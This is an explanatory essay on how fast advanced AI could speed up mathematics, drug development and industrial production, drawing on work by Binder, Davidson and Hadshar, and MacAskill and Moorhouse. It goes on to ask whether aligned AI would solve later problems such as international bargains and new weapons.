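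The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, was a larger job. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in October 2026. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. On another of the company's projects, Mehta writes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, staff imposed a loose hierarchy and taught the agents some mathematical taste, while the agents found many of their own tasks.

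AI needed less help with a discovery in computer science. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For *n* numbers, the textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one about *n*^1.9992. The exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

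Researchers had earlier proved that a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks would also give a fast method for 3SUM. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a fast method for one version of it, so the old proofs now yield faster methods for 3SUM and many other problems. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it found the method without further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result.

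The session produced 16 million tokens. Chan and colleagues equate 500,000 tokens with one working day of AI research, so this is only about 32 days' work for one person. The algebraic identity behind the algorithm dates from 1981, and the two authors had tried similar approaches with other identities without success. More hours of human work might not have been enough, because they lacked the right idea.

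The new method has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.02, so the method saves less than 2% of the time even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The exponent may improve, but a great advance in mathematics can leave the rest of the economy unchanged for a long time. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

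### What else science needs

In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals respond at their own speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Sometimes the data don't exist, as in particle physics, where there are many clever theories but few measurements that could decide between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superintelligence couldn't predict them far ahead. Rules such as the laws on clinical trials slow research further.

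Amodei still forecast that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expected it to prevent or cure most cancers and nearly all natural infectious diseases, and perhaps to double the human lifespan. His main reason was that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and scientists could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

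The 3SUM result gives this argument some support, because its central identity was also available for decades before anyone saw this use for it. But a mathematician can test such an idea at a desk, while testing whether CRISPR works in human cells requires someone to grow the cells and edit them.

AI has so far been much less helpful in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference.

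With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models it used are now well out of date. It also tested beginners, and written advice evidently didn't make up for their lack of lab practice. Experienced biologists already have that practice and might gain more from good ideas.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers several replies to the objection that experiments will hold science back. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine it. Even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance at all, mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and the parts of biology that rely on simulation could produce a century's worth of progress.

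The arithmetic is correct, but such a century would be very different from the last one. MacAskill and Moorhouse list penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops among the advances of 1925–2025, and all of these needed laboratories, test flights, reactors or fields. Progress in mathematics alone would also raise fewer of the dangers they worry about.

They also expect AI researchers to reuse old data and replace many physical experiments with simulations. AlphaFold is the best evidence for both ideas, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. Nobody has a comparable record of how untested drugs affect the human body over several years. Simulations can draw on existing measurements, but they can't reliably predict results that depend on an unknown mechanism.

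Better-chosen experiments should help in almost every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the most informative ones and analysing the results. An AI system could reject weak hypotheses before anyone tested them, or measure a thousand things in a trial that would otherwise measure ten. Researchers would learn more from each experiment, though slow experiments wouldn't finish any sooner.

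The reply is weakest for experiments that need large machines. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and the European laboratory CERN found it in 2012, four years after switching on a collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel. Better theorists in 1964 couldn't have established whether the particle existed without a collider. AI might design a cheaper collider, but builders would still have to construct it.

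The last reply is to run more experiments at once, first by moving people into laboratories and later by using robots. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported making about two-thirds of nearly 60 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly, but the software had misread many of the results. Better AI could probably fix that problem, so this kind of chemistry, in which an experiment can take only hours, may speed up a great deal. Experiments on patients may still take years.

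### The years it takes to develop a drug

*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, models the development of a typical new drug. The first three columns of the table give its figures. The last column is an optimistic, illustrative guess at what very capable AI could achieve if patients still had to take the drug and doctors still had to observe them.

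| Stage | Years | Chance of success | Years with very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | 0.5 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 | 69% | 0.5 |
| Phase 1 (safety and dose, in a few people) | 1.5 | 54% | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 (first real test of whether it works) | 2.5 | 34% | 1 |
| Phase 3 (large trial) | 2.5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | 0.5 |
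| Total | 13.5 | 4% | 4.5 |

AI could save the most time in finding the molecule. If it found the molecule instantly and changed nothing else, development would still take nine years. The rest of the savings in the table come from recruiting patients faster, planning each trial before the last one ends, and cutting paperwork. Some of these changes need the consent of regulators and hospitals. The American regulator moved in this direction in April 2025, when it announced plans to phase out animal tests for some drugs in favour of computer models and human cells.

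Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how much of this had happened by 2025. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, a third of the usual time. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The company published that result in 2025, about six years after starting. It still needed a larger trial to show that the benefit was real and lasting.

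Benefits seen early in a trial often disappear later. Recursion, another company that searches for drugs with AI, reported encouraging brain scans after patients had taken its drug REC-994 for a year. It dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit. With more intelligence, the company might have predicted this failure, but it found out only by waiting.

AI could also lower the failure rate of drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers results up to 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. Companies had apparently become better at designing safe molecules but not at knowing which biological targets matter, although ten trials are too few to be sure (the 95% range is roughly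 12% to 74%). With these rates in the first two phases, 22% of drugs entering human trials would reach patients, compared with 12% in Paul and colleagues' model.

Running more trials in parallel would further increase the number of new drugs, as long as there were enough patients, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for any one drug. That wait matters when researchers need to see how one generation of treatments performs before designing the next. If each round takes 13.5 years, about seven fit in a century. Cutting a round to 4.5 years would allow two in a decade, but fitting in seven would require each to take less than a year and a half.

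Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs only about a ninth as many. Moderna's COVID vaccine shows how fast a trial can go. Scientists settled its design within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the American regulator authorised it 11 months later. Governments paid for factories before the results came in, 30,000 people took part in the main trial, and the virus was spreading so widely that the difference between the vaccinated and placebo groups soon became clear.

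AI could hardly have made the design faster, so the vaccine is better evidence of what money and urgency can do than of what intelligence can do. The vaccine could also be tested quickly because people were catching the illness every day. A treatment to prevent dementia or extend life would take much longer to prove, unless regulators accepted an early sign, such as a change in the blood, as evidence that it worked. Scientists would first have to show that the sign predicts the outcome, which could take years of follow-up for a new kind of treatment. Amodei's forecast therefore seems plausible for laboratory discoveries but too fast for many of the treatments based on them.

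## How fast factories could build factories

Many experiments will stay slow until somebody builds more laboratories, power stations and chip factories. Robots that could build these could also build more robots, so physical production could then grow as fast as machines can copy themselves.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. A company can run a new AI system on a huge number of chips almost at once, but it would need years to manufacture the first few million robots, even with a perfect design.

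### From directed workers to tiny machines

Before robots are good enough to replace manual workers, AI could direct them. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would watch each job and give instructions in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double output by bringing most workers close to the level of the best. Running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. A forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests the tenfold gain could come within a few years.

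Tenfold is probably too high. The best workers tend to be at the best firms, so the first two gains overlap, and twice as many workers can't make twice as much without more machines. Binder is much more cautious about the gains from better management in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his 2026 series of posts. He cites data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

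In the second stage, robots take over the manual work. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts, and the network as a whole would grow, though no single robot would copy itself. To estimate how fast, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of what American manufacturing produced in 2022 with the value of the physical capital it used. Their note gives $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion. Both figures should be in trillions, since American manufacturing adds well over $2 trillion of value a year, but the mistake doesn't affect the ratio. Manufacturing takes about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much value as its capital is worth.

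If the new machines immediately help make more, the stock doubles sooner, in about 1.4 years (ln 2 × 2.1). Allowing for night shifts and better management, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a year or less, though one of their appendices concludes more vaguely with a "few years". The method is crude because it counts a dollar of frozen food as a dollar of new machinery, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

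The last stage relies on very small machines, because small things are generally faster to build. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies are complex enough to have brains, and in ideal conditions their numbers double in days. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots could eventually double in days or weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial system has to start from rock. The comparison is good evidence that complex bodies can grow quickly from refined ingredients, but weak evidence about how fast mining and smelting could be.

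### How learning shortens each doubling

Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. In most industries that Davidson and Hadshar looked at, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For the economy as a whole, it takes about three doublings, and for robots they expect one to five. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

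If costs halve after every *n* doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/*n*) times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold growth) | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

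The doubling time in the bottom row is shorter than any fly population's, so learning would presumably stall before then. Davidson and Hadshar's middle estimate still gives doubling times of hours. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots, each using as much energy as a human body. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number could grow a billionfold, which would allow a great deal of learning.

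But robots also need steel, cement and electricity, which industry already produces on a vast scale. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and 10¹⁴ robots would use 10,000, which is only about nine doublings more. If the whole industrial system learned at the economy's average rate, nine doublings would cut the doubling time eightfold, from a year to between six and seven weeks, which is closer to the doubling time of a rat population than to that of a fruit fly population.

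### A growth rate from input-output tables

Binder replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with a detailed account of what production requires. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The American government compiles them from a survey of businesses every five years, and the latest set covers about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. As Binder recounts, the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to forecast America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

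Binder uses these tables to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. For example, an imaginary economy has two industries, one making steel and the other making machines, and both use the same kind of machine. In a year, a machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel, and a machine in the machine factory turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine. So two machines, one in each industry, produce a third within a year, which is a growth rate of 0.5.

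If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.4. If both industries then work twice as many hours, each pair makes two new machines a year and the rate rises to 0.9, provided that machines wear out with age rather than use.

With 400 industries, the calculation becomes

*g***B***x* = *x* − **A***x* − **D***x*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. **A***x* is what the industries use up in production, **D***x* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and **B***x* is all the equipment and buildings they need to produce *x*. Whatever output is left on the right becomes new capital on the left. The von Neumann rate is the highest *g* at which every industry can grow together.

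In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If factories keep their present hours, output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in about 15 months (ln 2/0.56). If they run around the clock except for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 and output doubles in ten and a half months. If no machine ever stopped, the rate would be 1.26 and output would double in under seven months.

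In an economy growing at these rates, construction and machinery would make up more than a third of output, compared with about 6% today. Figures for other countries are similar to the American ones. A coarser version of the calculation, in which labour is free, gives doubling times from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

These growth rates include the cost of replacing workers. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot would cost $30,000 in mass production, since its parts resemble those of a car. If it does work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works day and night. Over a full year it would do about $263,000 worth of work. Full-size humanoids cost much more now because companies make so few of them. At $200,000, the payback time would be about nine months.

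Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the economy would take much longer to double, because robots need machines, materials and buildings to work in, and these take longer to produce. If robots and AI were free, the round-the-clock growth rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85. If they cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, it would fall to 0.46, which is a doubling every year and a half. The first robots would be extremely profitable because they would compete with human wages, but once robots were plentiful, each extra one would be worth much less.

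Other factors slow growth more. Mines have to use poorer ores as production grows, and energy becomes more expensive. A factory also ties up steel and concrete for months before it produces anything. If construction takes a year and the builders add materials steadily, the average piece sits unused for six months, which is the delay Binder assumes for buildings. He assumes one month for equipment. Finally, people consume some of the output. The table adds these factors one at a time.

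| Costs included | Growth rate at present factory hours | Growth rate with round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years to double) | 0.85 (0.8) |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) |
| Construction delays | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) |

Consumption has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. The last row comes from a standard economic model in which a planner balances present against future consumption. Rival countries might consume much less. If two equally large economies could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years.

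Better production methods could push the rates up again. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work there. He also replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life in an economy that had outgrown it. Some old methods also become attractive when labour is nearly free. For each tonne of steel, a 1947 mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less equipment. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

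Delays slow growth proportionally more at those speeds. If capital would grow at a rate *b* without delays, a delay of *L* years lowers the rate to *g*, where *g* = *b*e^(−*gL*). A six-month delay cuts a rate of 0.6 by about a fifth, to 0.47, and a rate of 2 by more than two-fifths, to 1.13. Very fast growth therefore depends on quick construction at least as much as on efficient machines.

### Why the first doubling is slow

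The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machines that make machines. Binder modelled the shift from today's mix to the right one and found that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again.

The economy of steel and machines behaves the same way. Suppose 90 of its 100 machines are in the steelworks, because people mostly buy things made of steel. The other 10 can at first make only 10 new machines a year. Even if every new machine goes to the machine works, the two industries take 2.2 years to reach the right balance. If machines don't wear out, the economy doubles after 2.4 years and doubles again 1.4 years later.

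In Binder's model, machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest to grow of the important industries, because it is already large and a power station needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity it sells. Since everything else needs energy, he treats its growth as the best single measure of the economy's size.

His timetable depends on savings and construction delays. If factories run round the clock, new capital is ready at once and people consume no more than they do today, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. If new capital takes six months to come into use and the economy invests half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% investment, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output gains almost nothing, because the industries that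 make equipment can't expand fast enough to use the money.

The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little, because automated factories soon pay for their own expansion. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into these factories, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%.

### Robots so far

The best data on robot production come from Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which estimates output in 2025 and its growth rate since 2022.

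| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued through 2026, factories would make about 64,000 this year. The trend may not last, because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and doubling production is easy when the numbers are so small. Robotic arms are a better guide to how a mature industry grows without a sudden jump in demand.

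Such a jump can greatly speed up production. American tank output was growing 2.6-fold a year before the Second World War effort accelerated it to 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber output went from no growth to growing 4.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière imagine robots becoming able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could then clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

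Building new factories would cause the first delay. A robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting an old car plant can take less than a year. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

After that, the tightest limit is a type of gearbox called a reducer, which turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. In Denain and Rivière's design, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. However, making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

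Binder's model has tens of millions of robots in use about four years after full automation. That is near the fast end of what Denain and Rivière's production figures allow, but unlike Binder, they assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Their figures therefore support a slow start of a few years but can't test the yearly doublings that come after it.

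### The dispute over chip factories

Chip production may be harder to expand than gearbox production. A chip factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to a technology review from Stanford.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* cites the supply of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print advanced chips, as one limit. Only ASML makes them, and each weighs 180 tons. ASML sold only 44 in 2024. The post says it ships about 65 a quarter, but that figure is close to ASML's sales of chip-printing machines of every kind. Superhuman engineers would also have to wait for test results. A chip goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so a factory has to process real wafers to find out what causes defects.

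When readers of his series raised the problem, Binder replied that chips would be only a small part of an automated economy's capital, even on pessimistic cost assumptions. He said the economy could make up for long construction times by starting more factories at once, but that he hadn't studied the question in detail and the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

An input-output table measures chips in dollars, as if more money always bought more of them. Starting ten chip factories at once helps only if ASML and its suppliers of mirrors and lasers can expand just as quickly, and you can't tell whether they can from any dollar total for the electronics industry.

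The number of chips that AI workers need matters even more. Binder's central estimate is that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. But he bases this on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which could plausibly fall anywhere within a 10,000-fold range. If AI needed 100 times as much computing power as he assumes, the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $330,000, or nearly five years of a $70,000 salary. At 1,000 times, it would cost $3.3 million. Binder accepts that this last case could slow growth a great deal, though he expects further research to bring the cost down quickly.

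Chip supply is therefore the strongest physical reason to doubt yearly doubling in the early years. This reason weakens later, since robots could build chip factories too, and many robots could run on older chips made without ASML's most advanced machines.

### Ores, oil and sunlight

Metals would not run out soon. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to use ore with about 0.25%. Mining a tonne of copper would then take twice as much equipment as now. But mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Iron is far more abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

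Oil is a more serious constraint. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and multiplying it by five at least 2,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would severely damage the climate.

An economy that stopped using fossil fuels would grow more slowly at first. At prices expected for 2030, Binder's round-the-clock rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 for nuclear power and to 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage. These rates mean doubling times of 1.4 and 1.5 years. The solar figure is too optimistic, because four hours of storage won't last through the night.

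Solar power is slow to expand because building the panels takes so much energy. If a power system needs *T* years to produce the energy that went into building it, it can't grow faster than 1/*T* a year. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts the energy payback time at about 1.6 years for solar power in today's economy. That limits growth to 0.64 a year, even if nothing else needs energy.

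Most of that energy goes into making panels last for decades. Binder's alternative is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, and replace after a year. With iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Once he includes the factories and the delays in building them, its output could double in about 16 days.

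The calculation is a limit, not a forecast. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also accepts that vehicles, robots and chips could hold growth back more than energy does. Still, the calculation removes one objection to doubling times of weeks, because sunlight could supply the energy for this if other industries kept up.

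It also suggests how far the growth could go. Covering all the world's land with these panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, more than 300 times what people use now. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 terawatts, and those of tin at about 1,000. But seawater could supply iodine, and engineers could probably design cells without caesium.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats the heat from computing as a threat to the planet's energy balance, and the same physics applies to steelworks. The effect is tiny at present, since 18 terawatts spread over the Earth's surface is about 0.035 watts per square metre.

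Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. One degree of warming therefore takes about 1.3 watts per square metre, or 660 terawatts of extra heat, which is 37 times present energy use. An economy that ran on nuclear power and doubled every year would reach that level in just over five years, and by the end of the sixth year the warming would be about 1.7°C.

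Solar power mostly avoids the problem of waste heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, though dark panels on pale desert would still add some heat. Waste heat is therefore a strong reason for a very large industrial economy to run on sunlight or move some industry off the planet, but it wouldn't prevent the first few doublings.

### Possible, but how likely?

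All of Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every job that industrial production requires, at a reasonable cost. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, growth may slow long before any metal runs short. Binder acknowledges that the usual forecasts of slow growth could be right if full automation never happens, but he argues that those forecasts would then depend on a claim about technology rather than economics.

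Vasco Grilo made a related objection in September 2026 when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because an input-output table can show how fast factories could multiply, but not when robots will be able to run them or whether factory owners will keep reinvesting.

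Rivalry would push owners to reinvest, as Binder argues, but doing so could be politically difficult in the first few years. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Households would pay more for cars and building work while most of the new output went into factories. Voters might well object, and the automated factories would still be a small enough part of the economy for a government to do without them.

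## Whether aligned AI would solve the remaining problems

Governments facing such choices during an industrial explosion would at least have very capable AI to advise them. Many people who expect superintelligence think this help would be enough, and that alignment is therefore the only problem people have to solve first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes the view that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems to Yudkowsky and to Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Barnes is a doubtful example, because her *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* (2021) lists several bad outcomes that could happen even if alignment succeeds. One is that AI gives a single ruthless person the power to steer society. A reader of *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Michael Dickens, defends the view more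 directly. The reader argues that a superintelligence with good values will probably solve the other problems too, and that if its values are bad, nobody will be able to do anything about those problems anyway.

### The case for waiting

Early work on other problems could turn out to be wasted. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence would outperform today's thinkers on fundamental questions in science and philosophy, so answering such a question now only provides the answer some years earlier. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers. If those researchers could divide the work perfectly, they would do in under half an hour what 100 people do in ten years. Bostrom suggested postponing some fundamental questions and working to make sure that competent successors exist to answer them.

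Waiting for AI to solve a problem makes sense only if AI capable of solving it is coming. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter for a book on AI ethics, examines an extreme version of the argument for waiting, that society should accept more climate damage now to build a superintelligence that will later repair it. It concludes that there isn't enough reason to think a system able to solve such problems is close. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but making a known problem worse in the hope that AI will fix it later would still be reckless.

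The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. The reader who replied to Dickens was imagining an AI that has good values of its own and acts on them. Another comment in the same discussion objects that almost nobody is trying to build one. Most alignment researchers are working on AI that does what people want, and such an AI would solve only the problems its users ask it to solve. Dickens gives the example of factory farming, which continues even though, he says, moral philosophers almost unanimously condemn it. Even if such an AI proved the philosophers right, it would close farms only if somebody with authority wanted it to.

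Dickens also doubts that AI will become good at philosophy in time. Developers need to grade an AI's work to train it, and although experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, they may not be able to say whether Kant was a better philosopher than Hume. He therefore expects AI to master AI research before philosophy. A reader, calebp, replied that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are. Both could be right, because the biggest decisions may come in the months when AI can already design its successor but still reasons poorly about ethics. METR found that current models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which gives Dickens's view some support.

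### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some work to AI. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster than chemists can, spending extra money on searching by hand today achieves little. But they think many of their grand challenges can't wait. The list includes new weapons, lock-in and digital minds, along with opportunities such as shared abundance. AI would make these challenges arrive sooner and closer together, but most of them aren't problems with AI itself, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution weren't about steam engines.

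Waiting for aligned AI to solve a problem fails if the problem arrives before AI can help with it. For example, a small group might seize a government using AI well short of superintelligence, and that group would then control any later superintelligence.

The chance to act may also pass early. Countries are working out norms for autonomous weapons now, before they build large drone armies, and early rules can last for decades.

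New institutions can take years to build, and AI can speed up only part of the work. Governments set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, and the resulting convention came into force in 1997. An AI system could have drafted the text in an afternoon, but governments would still have had to agree to let foreign inspectors into their factories. Leadership changes slowly too, because politicians and chief executives usually serve for years. The people in office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be there when it ends.

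After applying these tests, MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave two technologies mostly until later: nanotechnology, in the sense of machines that build things with atomic precision, and technology for reshaping people's preferences. They expect both to come late in a technology explosion, though they would like a few specialists to start now. Waiting seems right for the science but less convincing for any treaty on nanotechnology, because if a century of progress takes ten years, "late" could mean seven years away, and the chemical weapons convention took 17 years.

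### A certain fifth or a one-in-five chance

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever country does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

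A guaranteed fifth of the gains and a one-in-five chance of all of them give the same amount on average. The guarantee is better if extra wealth matters less the more a country already has. Suppose a country has resources of 1 today, superintelligence will add 1,000, and each doubling is worth as much as the last. A guaranteed fifth takes the country to 201, which is about 7.7 doublings. Winning everything takes it to 1,001, or about ten doublings, but a one-in-five chance of this is worth only about two doublings on average. The guarantee is almost four times as good, even though the loser in this example keeps what it has now.

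The same assumptions give the smallest guaranteed share *s* that a country should accept if its chance of winning is *p*:

1 + 1,000*s* = 1,001^*p*

| Chance of winning | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

A deal is therefore possible even when both countries are quite overconfident. If both think they have an 80% chance of winning, each should accept any share above 25%, which leaves plenty of room for agreement. If both think they have a 90% chance, their minimum shares add up to slightly more than the whole, so no deal will satisfy both. During an intelligence explosion, a country's confidence could rise from 50% to 95% within months, much faster than diplomats usually negotiate treaties.

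The argument works less well for power than for wealth. A government that wants to dominate its rival, or to spread its ideology as widely as possible, may value the last fifth as much as the first, and would then have no reason to prefer the guarantee.

The winner would also have to keep its promise after it had become strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this very challenging and hope that AI can help, for instance by checking that each side's automated army is bound by the treaty. But the technology to do this may arrive only after one country has pulled ahead. A bargain made today would need safeguards that already work, such as splitting control of essential chips and data centres between the two sides.

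### New weapons

Preparing for new weapons can't easily wait, because defences take time to build. The Black Death killed between a third and half of all Europeans, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that somebody could engineer a deadlier disease. They expect a technology explosion to lower the skill and money required to make one. The evidence that AI helps beginners is weak so far. In the 2026 trial, novices with AI did no better at laboratory tasks than those without it, though the models dated from mid-2025.

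Defenders have to protect almost everyone from an attacker who might need to succeed only once. Possible defences include protective equipment, far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and networks that detect new outbreaks. AI could improve the designs quickly, but workers or robots would still have to make and install billions of items. Even in Binder's model, a fully automated economy takes several years to double for the first time. Countries that wait for AI to design better masks could have none stockpiled when an outbreak begins.

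Drone swarms could also come early. Engineers can already build flying robots the size of a bumblebee. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, so somebody could build them in secret. A swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. AI might lead to cheaper defences, but governments will probably find it easier to agree on limits before their armies depend on drones.

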